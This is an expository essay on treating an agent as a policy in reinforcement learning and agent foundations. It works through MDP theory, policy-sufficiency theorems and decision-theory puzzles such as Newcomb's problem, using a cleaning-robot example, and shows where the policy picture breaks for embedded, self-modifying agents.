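# Modelling an agent as a policy: what it captures and what it leaves out for embedded and self-modifying agents

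## What a policy is and what it assumes about the agent

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation an agent can be in, the probability that it takes each possible action. Control engineers use policies to describe machines that react to what they measure, such as thermostats and autopilots. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, the policy is what the program learns. Agent foundations, a small field that tries to define mathematically what it means for a system to pursue a goal, has adopted the idea. People in all three fields routinely treat the policy as the whole agent, so two machines with the same policy count as the same agent, however different they are inside.

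This is harmless for a chess program, since no move on the board can alter the program. It is less clearly harmless for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, that can rewrite its own rule, or whose boundaries no one can locate precisely.

### A robot with two states

A cleaning robot has a battery that is either full or low. In either state, it can clean or return to its charger ("dock"). At each step, the robot observes the state and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that measures how well things went. This example simplifies the can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The penalty of −3 for letting the battery run out comes from that chapter, and the other numbers are illustrative.

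| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | clean | full | 0.8 | 1 |
| full | clean | low | 0.2 | 1 |
| full | dock | full | 1 | 0 |
| low | clean | low | 0.5 | 1 |
| low | clean | full (the battery died and someone carried the robot to the charger) | 0.5 | −3 |
| low | dock | full | 1 | 0 |

A table like this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto read this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to include everything about the past that still affects the future. For example, if the battery holds less charge every year, the state has to include the battery's age as well as whether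 its charge is "full" or "low".

A *state policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, depends only on the current state. If it never randomises, it is a list with one action per state, and the robot has four such policies. A *history policy* can depend on everything seen and done so far. "Dock after every third round of cleaning" is a history policy that no state policy can imitate, because the battery reading doesn't show how many rounds have passed. A history policy can respond differently to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten battery readings. In the worst case, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out, it requires a record of everything that has happened.

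To compare policies one needs a score. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future reward when the agent follows it from a given state:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t \;\Big|\; S_0=s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step into the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. Without discounting, the sum of rewards over an endless future could be infinite for both good and bad policies.

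The infinite sum turns out to be easy to handle, because the value of a state equals the expected reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state (the Bellman equation). For a cautious robot that cleans when full and docks when low, this gives two equations:

$$V(\text{full}) = 1 + 0.9\,[\,0.8\,V(\text{full}) + 0.2\,V(\text{low})\,], \qquad V(\text{low}) = 0.9\,V(\text{full})$$

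The solution is $V(\text{full}) \approx 8.47$. A reckless robot that cleans whatever the battery reads scores 5.07 from the same start.

### The probability of a whole history

The general theory drops the state. The agent takes an action $a_1$, receives a percept $e_1$ (usually an observation and a reward), takes $a_2$, and so on. The environment is a rule as well, $\nu(e \mid h, a)$, which gives the probability of each percept after history $h$ and action $a$. Put the two rules together and they fix the probability of everything that can happen. Jan Leike, in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), writes it as a product:

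$$\nu^\pi(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)$$

where $h_{<k}$ is the history before step $k$. Suppose the robot, when full, cleans with probability 0.9 and, when low, docks with probability 0.7. Starting from full, the chance that it cleans, drops to low, docks and ends up full again is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.126. The 0.9 and the 0.7 come from the policy; the 0.2 and the 1 come from the environment.

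Nearly all of the later theory depends on that clean split. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write the value of a policy as a sum over histories, where each history contributes its reward times a policy term times an environment term. An optimal policy is a $\pi$ that maximizes this sum with the environment term held fixed. Since $\pi$ is all the agent contributes, it is natural to let it stand for the agent. Leike does so explicitly: "Usually we do not distinguish between agent and policy."

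A policy can also describe an agent that learns. A robot that finds out over a month that the hallway drains its battery will behave differently in the same battery state from one week to the next, so no single state policy describes it. A single history policy describes the robot throughout, because the month's experience is part of the history. Sutton and Barto prefer to say that learning changes the policy. This is only a difference in convention, but it matters for what follows because ordinary learning does not change a history policy.

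Often the agent cannot see the state. Suppose the robot has only a battery gauge that is right 90% of the time. After one round of cleaning from full, the battery is low with probability 0.2. If the gauge now reads "low", Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. This probability distribution over hidden states is a *belief state*, and the model is a partially observable MDP. Given a correct model, the belief state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future, so the robot can act on the belief without storing the history. This turns a history policy back into a state policy, but one defined over a continuum of belief states instead of two battery states.

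### Where the picture came from

Richard Bellman began working on multistage decisions at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1949. In the passages of his autobiography that Dreyfus collected in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, he recalls repeatedly meeting problems in which the best use of a resource depended on how much of it remained and how much time was left. These problems brought back an idea that had intrigued him before, that a solution can be "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do" rather than just a set of numbers. He called this rule a policy, and only later realized that it was also the mathematical form of feedback control. His paper *A Markovian decision process* (1957) came from a problem about when to replace industrial equipment.

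Ronald Howard came to the same mathematics through mail-order catalogues. Howard (2002) recalls a model for the retailer Sears, Roebuck with about 50 states, one transition per season, and a reward equal to the profit less the cost of the catalogues. The best policy differed from the one that earned most in the current season, and was expected to increase profit by a few percent, or several million dollars a year. Howard found it by value iteration, which applies the Bellman recursion repeatedly until the values settle. He suspected there was a more direct method, and after about six months' work he developed policy iteration, which evaluates a whole policy, improves it state by state, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

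The Sears problem seems to fit the policy picture about as well as any problem could. The policy was a table in an office. Customers presumably never saw it, the mail room sent what it prescribed, and mailing a catalogue could not change it.

Bellman acknowledged that the control theory of the time assumed that one has cause and effect under control, knows the objective and the duration, knows what to observe, and can measure it with arbitrary accuracy. In the real world, he wrote, "none of these assumptions are uniformly valid". These assumptions all concern the world and what the decision-maker knows about it, not the decision-maker's own make-up. Decades later, David Abel and colleagues criticized the same gap in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They wrote that the MDP comes to mind at once as the standard mathematical model of an environment, but that most people asked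 for a standard model of an agent can at best name a learning algorithm, which they think is a mistake.

### Five assumptions about the agent

The product formula describes a real machine correctly only under five assumptions, all of which the cleaning robot can violate: the rule is fixed, the chosen action is the one executed, the rule affects the world only through the actions, the agent's boundary is given, and computing the action uses no time or other resources.

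If the robot drives through a puddle, water may get into its case and flip a few bits of its program, so that a different rule picks its actions from then on. The formula cannot represent this change because it uses the same $\pi$ in every factor. Wyeth and Hutter describe the classic idealised agent as one whose policy is "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment", like a person playing a video game. Defining $\pi$ as whatever the robot ends up doing, water damage included, does not work in general, because $\pi(a \mid h)$ may depend only on what the robot has sensed and done, and the robot may not have sensed the water. Two robots with identical histories would act differently if one were wet inside and the other dry.

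A worn motor causes a different problem. The program is intact and selects "dock", but three times in ten the robot fails to get over the edge of the rug and keeps cleaning where it is. The cautious policy's value at full drops from 8.47 to 7.76. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model this with an extra function, $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ actually occurs when the policy is $\pi$ and the state is $s$. An ordinary MDP is the special case $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s)$. A worn motor can be modelled more simply by defining the action as the *signal* to dock and including the motor's failures in the transition probabilities. That doesn't work when the interference depends on the policy itself, for instance when an overseer inspects the program before letting it act, which is why their function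 takes the whole of $\pi$ as an argument.

Now suppose the owner reads the code. She learns that the robot never cleans on a low battery, so she lets the children eat biscuits on the carpet whenever the light turns amber. The amount of dirt the robot meets now depends on its rule, even if on one occasion it happens to clean on a low battery. The environment term must therefore include $\pi$, which makes this a *policy-dependent environment*. (If she had worked out the habit only by watching this robot, the term would not need $\pi$, because the robot's past actions are already in the history.) Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give a real case, in which human drivers bully self-driving cars because they know the cars are cautious. Suppose a test of a careful driving style has one car choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive.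 Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using that day, so the test makes caution look good. If the careful policy is then deployed widely and people hear about it, travel times get worse. Reinforcement learning still assumes by default that the environment doesn't depend on the policy, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats this as the standard assumption.

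Sutton and Barto's rule of thumb is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. They describe the boundary as "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". The rule puts a robot's charger, and even its motors and sensors, outside the agent. It also seems to put the memory chip that holds the program outside, and it becomes unclear what is left inside. They explain that, in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards for a task settles the boundary. In one exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions happen at the pedals, at the tyres, in the muscles or in the choice of destination, and whether anything but convenience favours one answer. Convenience is a good guide for an engineer who stands outside the system and needs to get a task running, but it doesn't help an agent that has to work out for itself which parts of the world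 it controls.

A robot comparing a few million routes to its charger can run its battery flat before it chooses one. This cannot happen in an MDP, where the time steps are stages of decision that need not correspond to fixed intervals of real time, and the state doesn't change while the agent chooses an action. Philip Agre and Ian Horswill stressed in *Lifeworld Analysis* that a policy models an agent's behaviour, not the process that produces it. Abel and colleagues make the same point about their own definition in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023), where they write that treating an agent as a function of its history "ignores all of the mechanisms" behind the behaviour. Those mechanisms use time, memory and energy from the world the agent is acting on. In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), Lewandowski and colleagues model this by having the environment's own dynamics simulate the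 agent. They don't have to impose a capacity limit by hand, since an environment always has more capacity than any agent inside it.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

An agent is *dualistic* if it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. The five assumptions roughly follow from taking that separation literally. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add that the environment has no information about such an agent beyond these actions and percepts, which rules out the owner with the source code. They consider dualism accurate for programs that play chess, Go or video games. The best-known dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal, which plans optimally under a simplicity-weighted mixture of all computable environments.

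An *embedded agent* is one that the environment contains, computes and can change. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), which set out a research agenda on the subject, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who plays real life. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world, is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of it, can reason about and improve herself, and has no well-defined channels for input and output. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these four features are entangled, as the robot illustrates. Because it has parts, water can rewrite its program and its motor can wear out. Because it is smaller than its world, it has to think with limited computation, and the world can also contain a second robot with the same code. Whether the first robot should then regard itself as controlling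 both is a harder version of the boundary problem, since the answer depends on what counts as "yourself".

The difference also shows up in the mathematics. Everitt and colleagues give an embedded agent a model of the world with a hidden state $s$ that can influence both what the agent does and what it perceives:

$$\mu(s)\prod_{k}\mu(a_k\mid s,h_{<k})\;\mu(e_k\mid s,h_{<k},a_k)$$

In Leike's product, the action depended only on the history, but here $s$ appears in both kinds of factor. Suppose $s$ is the water in the robot's case, which makes the robot dock at odd moments and will soon short the battery. Docking is still a way to recharge, but it is now also evidence of a coming short circuit. A robot deciding whether to dock has to decide whether and how to take that evidence into account.

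## Theorems that show when a policy is enough

Suppose the cleaning robot is dry, its motor works, nobody has read its code, everyone agrees where the robot ends and the room begins, and it decides instantly. Then all five assumptions hold, and we can prove that the policy determines everything about the agent's behaviour that an outside observer could measure, and that a much simpler policy often gets just as much reward.

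### The same policy produces the same histories

Two robots with the same history policy in the same environment are equally likely to produce any given finite history, because every factor in Leike's product is the same for both. Endless histories need one more step, because any particular endless history usually has probability zero. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on MDPs, takes this step with the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, a standard result from probability theory by which the probabilities of all finite beginnings fix a single distribution over endless histories. The total reward, the time until the first flat battery and anything else one can compute from the history therefore have the same distribution for both robots, whatever environment they share.

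A policy's outcomes against every opponent also nearly determine the policy. In *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, Main and Randour (2022) study the strategies, or policies, of players who move a pebble around a graph. They prove that two strategies have the same outcomes against every opponent exactly when they agree on each history that one of them can bring about. To show that strategies with the same outcomes agree in this way, the proof starts with the probability that a history occurs and continues with a certain action and next state. Dividing this by the probability of the history and by the environment's factor gives the strategy's probability for that action.

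Enough observation in enough environments therefore determines the policy, except at histories the policy never produces. The cautious robot never cleans on a low battery, so its program could contain any instruction for what to do after cleaning on one, and no test would reveal it. This assumes that the robot executes the action it chose. If a worn motor keeps it cleaning after it selects "dock", and its log records that it cleaned, the robot reaches a history that its policy could not have produced and follows the untested instruction.

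### Why the current state is usually enough

In an MDP one can also throw away most of a history policy without losing any reward. The proof uses the *occupancy measure*, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}^\pi(S_t=s,\,A_t=a)$$

The entries of the occupancy measure add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying each entry by the expected reward for that state and action, then adding up the results, gives the value of the policy. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value, whatever the rewards are.

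For every history policy and every starting distribution, some state policy has exactly the same occupancy measure. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) credits Borkar with discovering this for discounted problems. To build the state policy, look at how the history policy divides its discounted visits to a state among the actions, and choose actions in those proportions:

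$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho^\pi(s,a)}{\rho^\pi(s)},\qquad \rho^\pi(s)=\sum_b\rho^\pi(s,b)$$

(In a state the history policy never visits, any choice will do.) To see that this works, count the visits to a state $s'$. They consist of the probability $\mu(s')$ of starting there, plus $\gamma$ times whatever flows in from other states:

$$\rho(s')=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\rho(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

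The visits of the history policy satisfy this equation, because $\rho^\pi(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)$ is $\rho^\pi(s,a)$. The visits of the new state policy satisfy it too. With $\gamma$ below 1 the system has only one solution, so the two policies have the same visits.

This match can lose the order of actions. Suppose a machine has two buttons, a and b, and only one state. A history policy presses them alternately, starting with a. With $\gamma=0.5$, the presses of a have a total discounted weight of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and the presses of b have 1/2 + 1/8 + … = 2/3, so a has two thirds of the total. A state policy can't alternate reliably, because the state is always the same, but it can press a with probability 2/3 every time. If pressing a gives a reward of 3 and pressing b gives none, each policy has an expected discounted reward of 4.

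The two policies produce quite different action sequences. The alternating policy always begins abab. The random policy begins that way about 5% of the time, and 44% of the time it begins aa, which the alternating policy never does. A bonus for switching buttons would distinguish them, because after the first press the alternating policy would collect it every time and the random policy only four times in nine. The theorem doesn't cover such a bonus, because the bonus depends on the previous action as well as the current state and action. The theorem would apply if the state included the last button pressed, but then alternating would itself be a state policy. The match is also specific to the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.9$ the share of a under alternation is about 53%, so the random policy would have to press a with that probability instead.

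The matching state policy also depends on the starting state, as RL Theory stresses. Suppose a cleaning robot is reckless forever if it starts with a full battery and cautious forever if it starts with a low one. Its value is 5.07 from full and 7.63 from low. No single state policy has both values, because 7.63 is the highest value any policy can achieve from low, and a state policy that achieves it must also act optimally at full, which gives it a value of 8.47 there instead of 5.07.

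The value 7.63 is the maximum because of what RL Theory calls the Fundamental Theorem: in a finite discounted MDP, some deterministic state policy does at least as well as every history policy from every starting state. The proof starts with state policies. Let $V(s)$ be the highest value that any state policy achieves from $s$, and in each state pick the action that maximises the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V$ of the next state. Following this rule for one step and then receiving the discounted $V$ of the state reached is worth at least $V(s)$ in expectation. Following it for two steps first is worth at least as much as following it for one, and so on. After $k$ steps, the remaining $V$ term is weighted by $\gamma^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows, so the policy that always picks these actions achieves at least $V$ from every state. For any history policy and starting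 state, some state policy has the same occupancy measure from that start and therefore the same value, which is at most $V$.

For the cleaning robot, docking on a low battery is worth 7.63, while cleaning once and following the cautious policy from then on is worth 6.25. On a full battery, cleaning is worth 8.47 and docking 7.63. No single departure improves on the cautious policy, so by the theorem no scheme with a longer memory can improve on it either.

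The result also makes planning feasible. With the 50 states of Howard's catalogue problem and two choices in each, there are about $10^{15}$ deterministic state policies, but value iteration doesn't have to list them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, it comes within 0.01 of the best values after 66 sweeps through the states. The finiteness condition matters because if there were infinitely many actions and action $n$ gave a reward of $1-1/n$, every action would have a better one after it and no optimal policy would exist.

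### When the agent cannot see the state

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how badly an agent can do when it can't see the state and has no memory. In its example, two states look identical to the agent. In one of them, action A gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while B gives $-R$ and leaves it where it is. In the other state, the roles of A and B are reversed. An agent that could see the state would receive $R$ at every step.

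A memoryless deterministic policy has to choose the same action always. At best it earns $R$ once, lands in the wrong state, and then loses $R$ at every step. A memoryless random policy that tosses a fair coin averages zero. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ the returns are:

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 |
| Alternates A and B, from the worse starting state | 8 |
| Tosses a fair coin at each step | 0 |
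| Always the same action, from the better starting state | −8 |

The coin beats the best deterministic policy whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5, and raising $R$ can make its advantage arbitrarily large. The occupancy argument fails here because it would require choosing A in one hidden state and B in the other. A fair coin presses A about as often as the alternating policy does, but its presses no longer match the states in which they are rewarded.

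Flipping a coin helps only because the agent has no memory. An agent that records its last action and payoff can work out after a single step which state it is in. More generally, an agent that keeps a belief state does not need to randomise.

An agent without memory may have no policy that is best at every observation. Singh and colleagues give another example, in which choosing A more often raises the value at one observation and lowers it at another. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy by some overall measure is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Some learning algorithms still often find good memoryless policies in practice.

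### Tossing a coin once or at every step

An agent can also give button $a$ two thirds of the discounted total by tossing a weighted coin once, before the start, and then pressing $a$ forever with probability 2/3 or $b$ forever with probability 1/3. One-off random choices like this help when no single deterministic state policy meets all of an owner's demands, such as a lot of cleaning and little noise. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a single random choice among $d+1$ deterministic state policies can match any policy's expected scores on $d$ kinds of reward at once. Their theorem covers processes that end and that, roughly, no policy can prolong indefinitely.

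The sequences can still differ when the scores are equal, since a machine that tosses its coin only once never produces ab. Kuhn's theorem, a 1953 result in game theory, is about matching the whole distribution over histories. It compares a *mixed* strategy, which picks a deterministic strategy at random before play and sticks to it, with a *behaviour* strategy, which randomises afresh at each decision. A history policy in the sense used here is a behaviour strategy. The theorem, as stated in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025), is that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy if and only if the game has *perfect recall*, meaning that players remember everything they once knew and every choice they made. Most textbooks prove only that perfect recall is sufficient, but Kuhn also proved that it is necessary.

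For the machine with two buttons, the equivalent policy presses a with probability 2/3 the first time and then keeps repeating its first press. In general, we take the deterministic strategies compatible with the agent's own actions so far, weight them by their original probabilities, and calculate how likely each next action is. To convert a policy back into a distribution over deterministic strategies, we randomly choose an action in advance for every history that might arise, using the policy's probabilities. These choices form a deterministic strategy, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) gives this as the standard construction.

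Suppose a robot turns left or right at each of two doors, and erases its record of the first turn before it reaches the second. If it tosses a coin once at the start to choose both turns, it can go left twice half the time and right twice half the time. It can't do this with a separate toss at each door, because the second turn can't depend on the first, so randomizing at both doors sometimes produces one left and one right. Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) has a one-player example with four endings, where separate tosses likewise can't produce the first ending half the time and the last ending half the time. The best-known example of imperfect recall is the absent-minded driver, who can't tell whether he has already passed an exit.

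Real machines have a related limitation even when they don't deliberately erase anything. Main and Randour show that Kuhn's equivalence fails for strategies with finite memory. For example, tossing a fair coin at every step requires no memory, but a robot with ten bits of memory that can randomise only when it is switched on can't reproduce this behaviour indefinitely. The robot has 1,024 possible memory states, and once one recurs it is in a loop. On the machine with two buttons, its presses therefore start to repeat within 1,024 steps, and choosing at random among such robots doesn't avoid this because each of them eventually repeats.

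Kuhn's construction also helps show which random variations inside an agent its policy can account for. Suppose robots leave the factory with small random differences in wiring that affect their choices and nothing else. Averaging over the wiring, with weights that depend on how the robot has behaved so far, gives one ordinary history policy. Averaging over the water in the robot's casing would instead give a rule that varies from room to room, because the water affects the battery as well as the choices, and how likely it is depends on where the puddles are. A policy is supposed to be the same rule in every room.

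### Why a learning algorithm is a fixed policy

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, seems to violate the assumption that the rule is fixed. It keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates how good each action is in each state. After each step it moves one entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

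Usually the agent takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random.

The cleaning robot starts with a table of zeros, with $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.15$, and breaks ties in favour of cleaning. It cleans on a full battery, earns 1 and its battery drops to low, which raises the entry for cleaning on full to 0.1. Both entries for low are still 0, so it now cleans with probability 0.925. If it does and the battery dies, the entry for cleaning on low becomes 0.1 × (−3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = −0.291, which is below the 0 for docking. The next time the battery is low, the robot cleans with probability 0.075.

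The state policy has changed, but the history policy has not. Anyone with the algorithm could have calculated both numbers, 0.925 after the short history and 0.075 after the long one, before switching the robot on. Random starting values, such as a neural network's initial weights, do not change this, because by Kuhn's theorem one random draw at the start can be converted into an ordinary history policy.

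*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) builds its account of learning on this observation. It represents learning as a *learning rule* $\sigma$ that picks a policy $\sigma(h)$ from some set after each history $h$, and the agent then acts as that policy prescribes. One experiment compared two versions of Q-learning on ten mazes with different walls and rewards. At each step there was a one in a thousand chance of an unannounced switch to another maze. The version that kept the step size $\alpha$ at 0.1 earned more on average than the version that gradually reduced it to zero. This doesn't contradict the Fundamental Theorem, because the agent sees its position but not which maze is active. Both versions are fixed history policies, but the one with constant $\alpha$ keeps responding to new evidence.

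Because of this generality, whether an agent counts as learning depends on which set of policies one uses to describe it. Abel and colleagues prove that one can describe any agent, in infinitely many ways, as switching between policies that differ from it. For example, one can describe a thermostat that never learns as switching between "always heat" and "never heat". Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of set isn't arbitrary in practice, because the designer has usually picked a neural network of a certain size, and the policies its possible weights can produce are the natural set. Even so, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given agent will ever settle on one policy in a given set.

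Engineers usually use "fixed policy" in a narrower sense, to mean a policy whose weights no longer change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should not be fixed in that sense. AlphaGo stopped learning before its match against Lee Sedol. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers more than 400 million times a day, records which suggestions they accept and is updated at least every two hours. The reported result is a 28% higher acceptance rate with 21% fewer suggestions. Behdin et al. say a frozen policy is good enough when the environment is within the agent's capacity, as with the program that solved checkers.

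Cursor Tab can still be a single history policy, but only if "the agent" includes the training servers and whatever procedure approves each new version. If staff base that approval on information the system never records, the policy cannot include that information. A policy can be a fixed rule even if nobody can foresee what it will do. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders learns as it runs. Its team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and tested the system at length before launching it globally.

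### A lookup table and a planner

Two cleaning robots might both follow the cautious policy. One stores a table with two entries, "full: clean" and "low: dock". The other stores the probabilities and rewards of the MDP and runs value iteration before every action. Since they have the same policy, no experiment limited to actions and percepts can distinguish them in any environment.

The table does run faster than the planner, since it takes one lookup while the planner sweeps through its states dozens of times. The theorems ignore computation time, which is why theories of bounded optimality rank programs on a given machine instead of policies. But a table can need far more memory than the agent it reproduces. A table works well for two states, but to reproduce a Q-learning robot for only a hundred steps, it would need an entry for each possible sequence of battery readings, about $10^{30}$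 of them, whereas the robot stores four numbers.

Faults also affect the two robots differently. A single wrong bit can turn "low: dock" into "low: clean", which lowers the table robot's value from 8.47 to 5.07. A fault in the planner may not change its policy. If the stored chance that cleaning drains a full battery jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, value iteration still arrives at the cautious policy. But if the penalty loses its minus sign, a dead battery counts as a gain of 3, and the planner selects actions that lead to one. In this small world, that only means cleaning when the battery is low. A planner with more actions could find quicker ways to run down its battery, while a faulty table entry affects only the state it belongs to.

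The table gives two instructions without the reasons for them, while the planner's code lets a reader calculate that the robot would start cleaning on a low battery if the stored penalty were below about 0.24 instead of 3. The owner would want to know this before editing the penalty, but she could watch the robot for years without learning it.

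## Thought experiments in which the whole policy matters

When all five assumptions hold, an agent loses nothing by choosing its actions one at a time. The cleaning robot docks on a low battery whether it considers that action alone or compares whole policies in advance. The two methods can lead to different choices if the world responds to the agent's rule, as with the owner who reads the robot's code, or if the agent can't tell which of several decisions it is making. Philosophers and economists have mostly studied these differences through thought experiments small enough to work through completely.

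### Boxes, twins and a coin

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. One-boxers then average $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000. But by the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the box or not, and either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

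Each line of reasoning has a decision theory behind it. Let $s$ be the hidden state, here the contents of the opaque box, and $u(s,a)$ the payoff of action $a$ in that state. An agent picks the action with the highest score, and the two theories compute the score differently:

$$\text{evidential: }\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(s,a)\qquad\qquad \text{causal: }\sum_s P(s)\,u(s,a)$$

An evidential agent treats its own action as evidence about $s$. A full box is 75% likely if it one-boxes and 25% likely if it two-boxes, so it one-boxes. A causal agent assigns the same probability to a full box whichever action it considers, so it always expects $1,000 more from two-boxing.

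The predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability $q$, one-boxing is worth $q$ million dollars and two-boxing is worth $1-q$ million plus 1,000 dollars, so an evidential agent one-boxes whenever $q$ is above 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues therefore argue that problems of this form are fairly common. Employers guess whether an employee is trustworthy and parents guess what their children intend, usually with better than even success, and someone who can read an AI's source code might do much better.

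Evidential agents do not always do better than causal ones. Suppose a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but it is evidence of one, so an evidential agent declines. A causal agent pets the kitten and is better off. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility an agent following it obtains, and conclude from the two cases that neither theory is the final answer.

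*Updateless* choice is a third option. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff, judged before it observes anything, and then follows that policy whatever it observes. This alone does not settle Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues point out that a causal agent that picked its policy at any time after birth would still two-box if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth. Like them, we will treat predictions and copies as varying with the policy, so the updateless agent one-boxes.

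In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program sit in separate rooms, and each can cooperate or defect. With payoffs from Cooper and colleagues, both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A causal agent defects, because defecting earns it 2 more whatever the other copy does. An evidential agent cooperates, because its copy will presumably do the same. An updateless agent chooses the probability $p$ with which each copy independently cooperates. Each copy's expected payoff is $3p^2+5p(1-p)+2(1-p)^2$, which simplifies to $2+p$, so the best policy is always to cooperate.

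Evidential and updateless agents choose differently in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. On tails it asks for the $100. Once the agent learns that the coin came up tails, paying can no longer gain it anything, so both causal and evidential agents refuse, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950.

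| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 75% accuracy | both boxes: $251,000 | one box: $750,000 | one box: $750,000 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect: 2 | cooperate: 3 | cooperate: 3 |
| Counterfactual mugging, averaged over the toss | refuse: $0 | refuse: $0 | pay: $4,950 |

Paying on tails can be part of a policy that makes money however the coin lands. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 on heads as well as on tails, and each time adds $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 in either case, while one that always refuses ends up with nothing. At the moment of choice, a causal agent still prefers to refuse.

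*Embedded Agency* gives an equivalent problem that doesn't need an uncannily accurate predictor. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at reasoning about Alice, then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she loses 25 cents every time. She therefore has to hide her low cards to keep her high cards secret.

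### The absent-minded driver

Planning and acting can conflict even when nobody is predicting anyone. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a driver sitting in a bar and planning his trip home. If he takes the first exit from the highway, he ends up in a disastrous area (payoff 0). If he takes the second, he gets home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

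Let $p$ be the probability that he continues at a junction. It has to be the same at both, since he can't tell them apart. From the bar, the trip is worth

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

The expected payoff is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing gives 1, always exiting gives 0, and tossing a fair coin gives 1.25.

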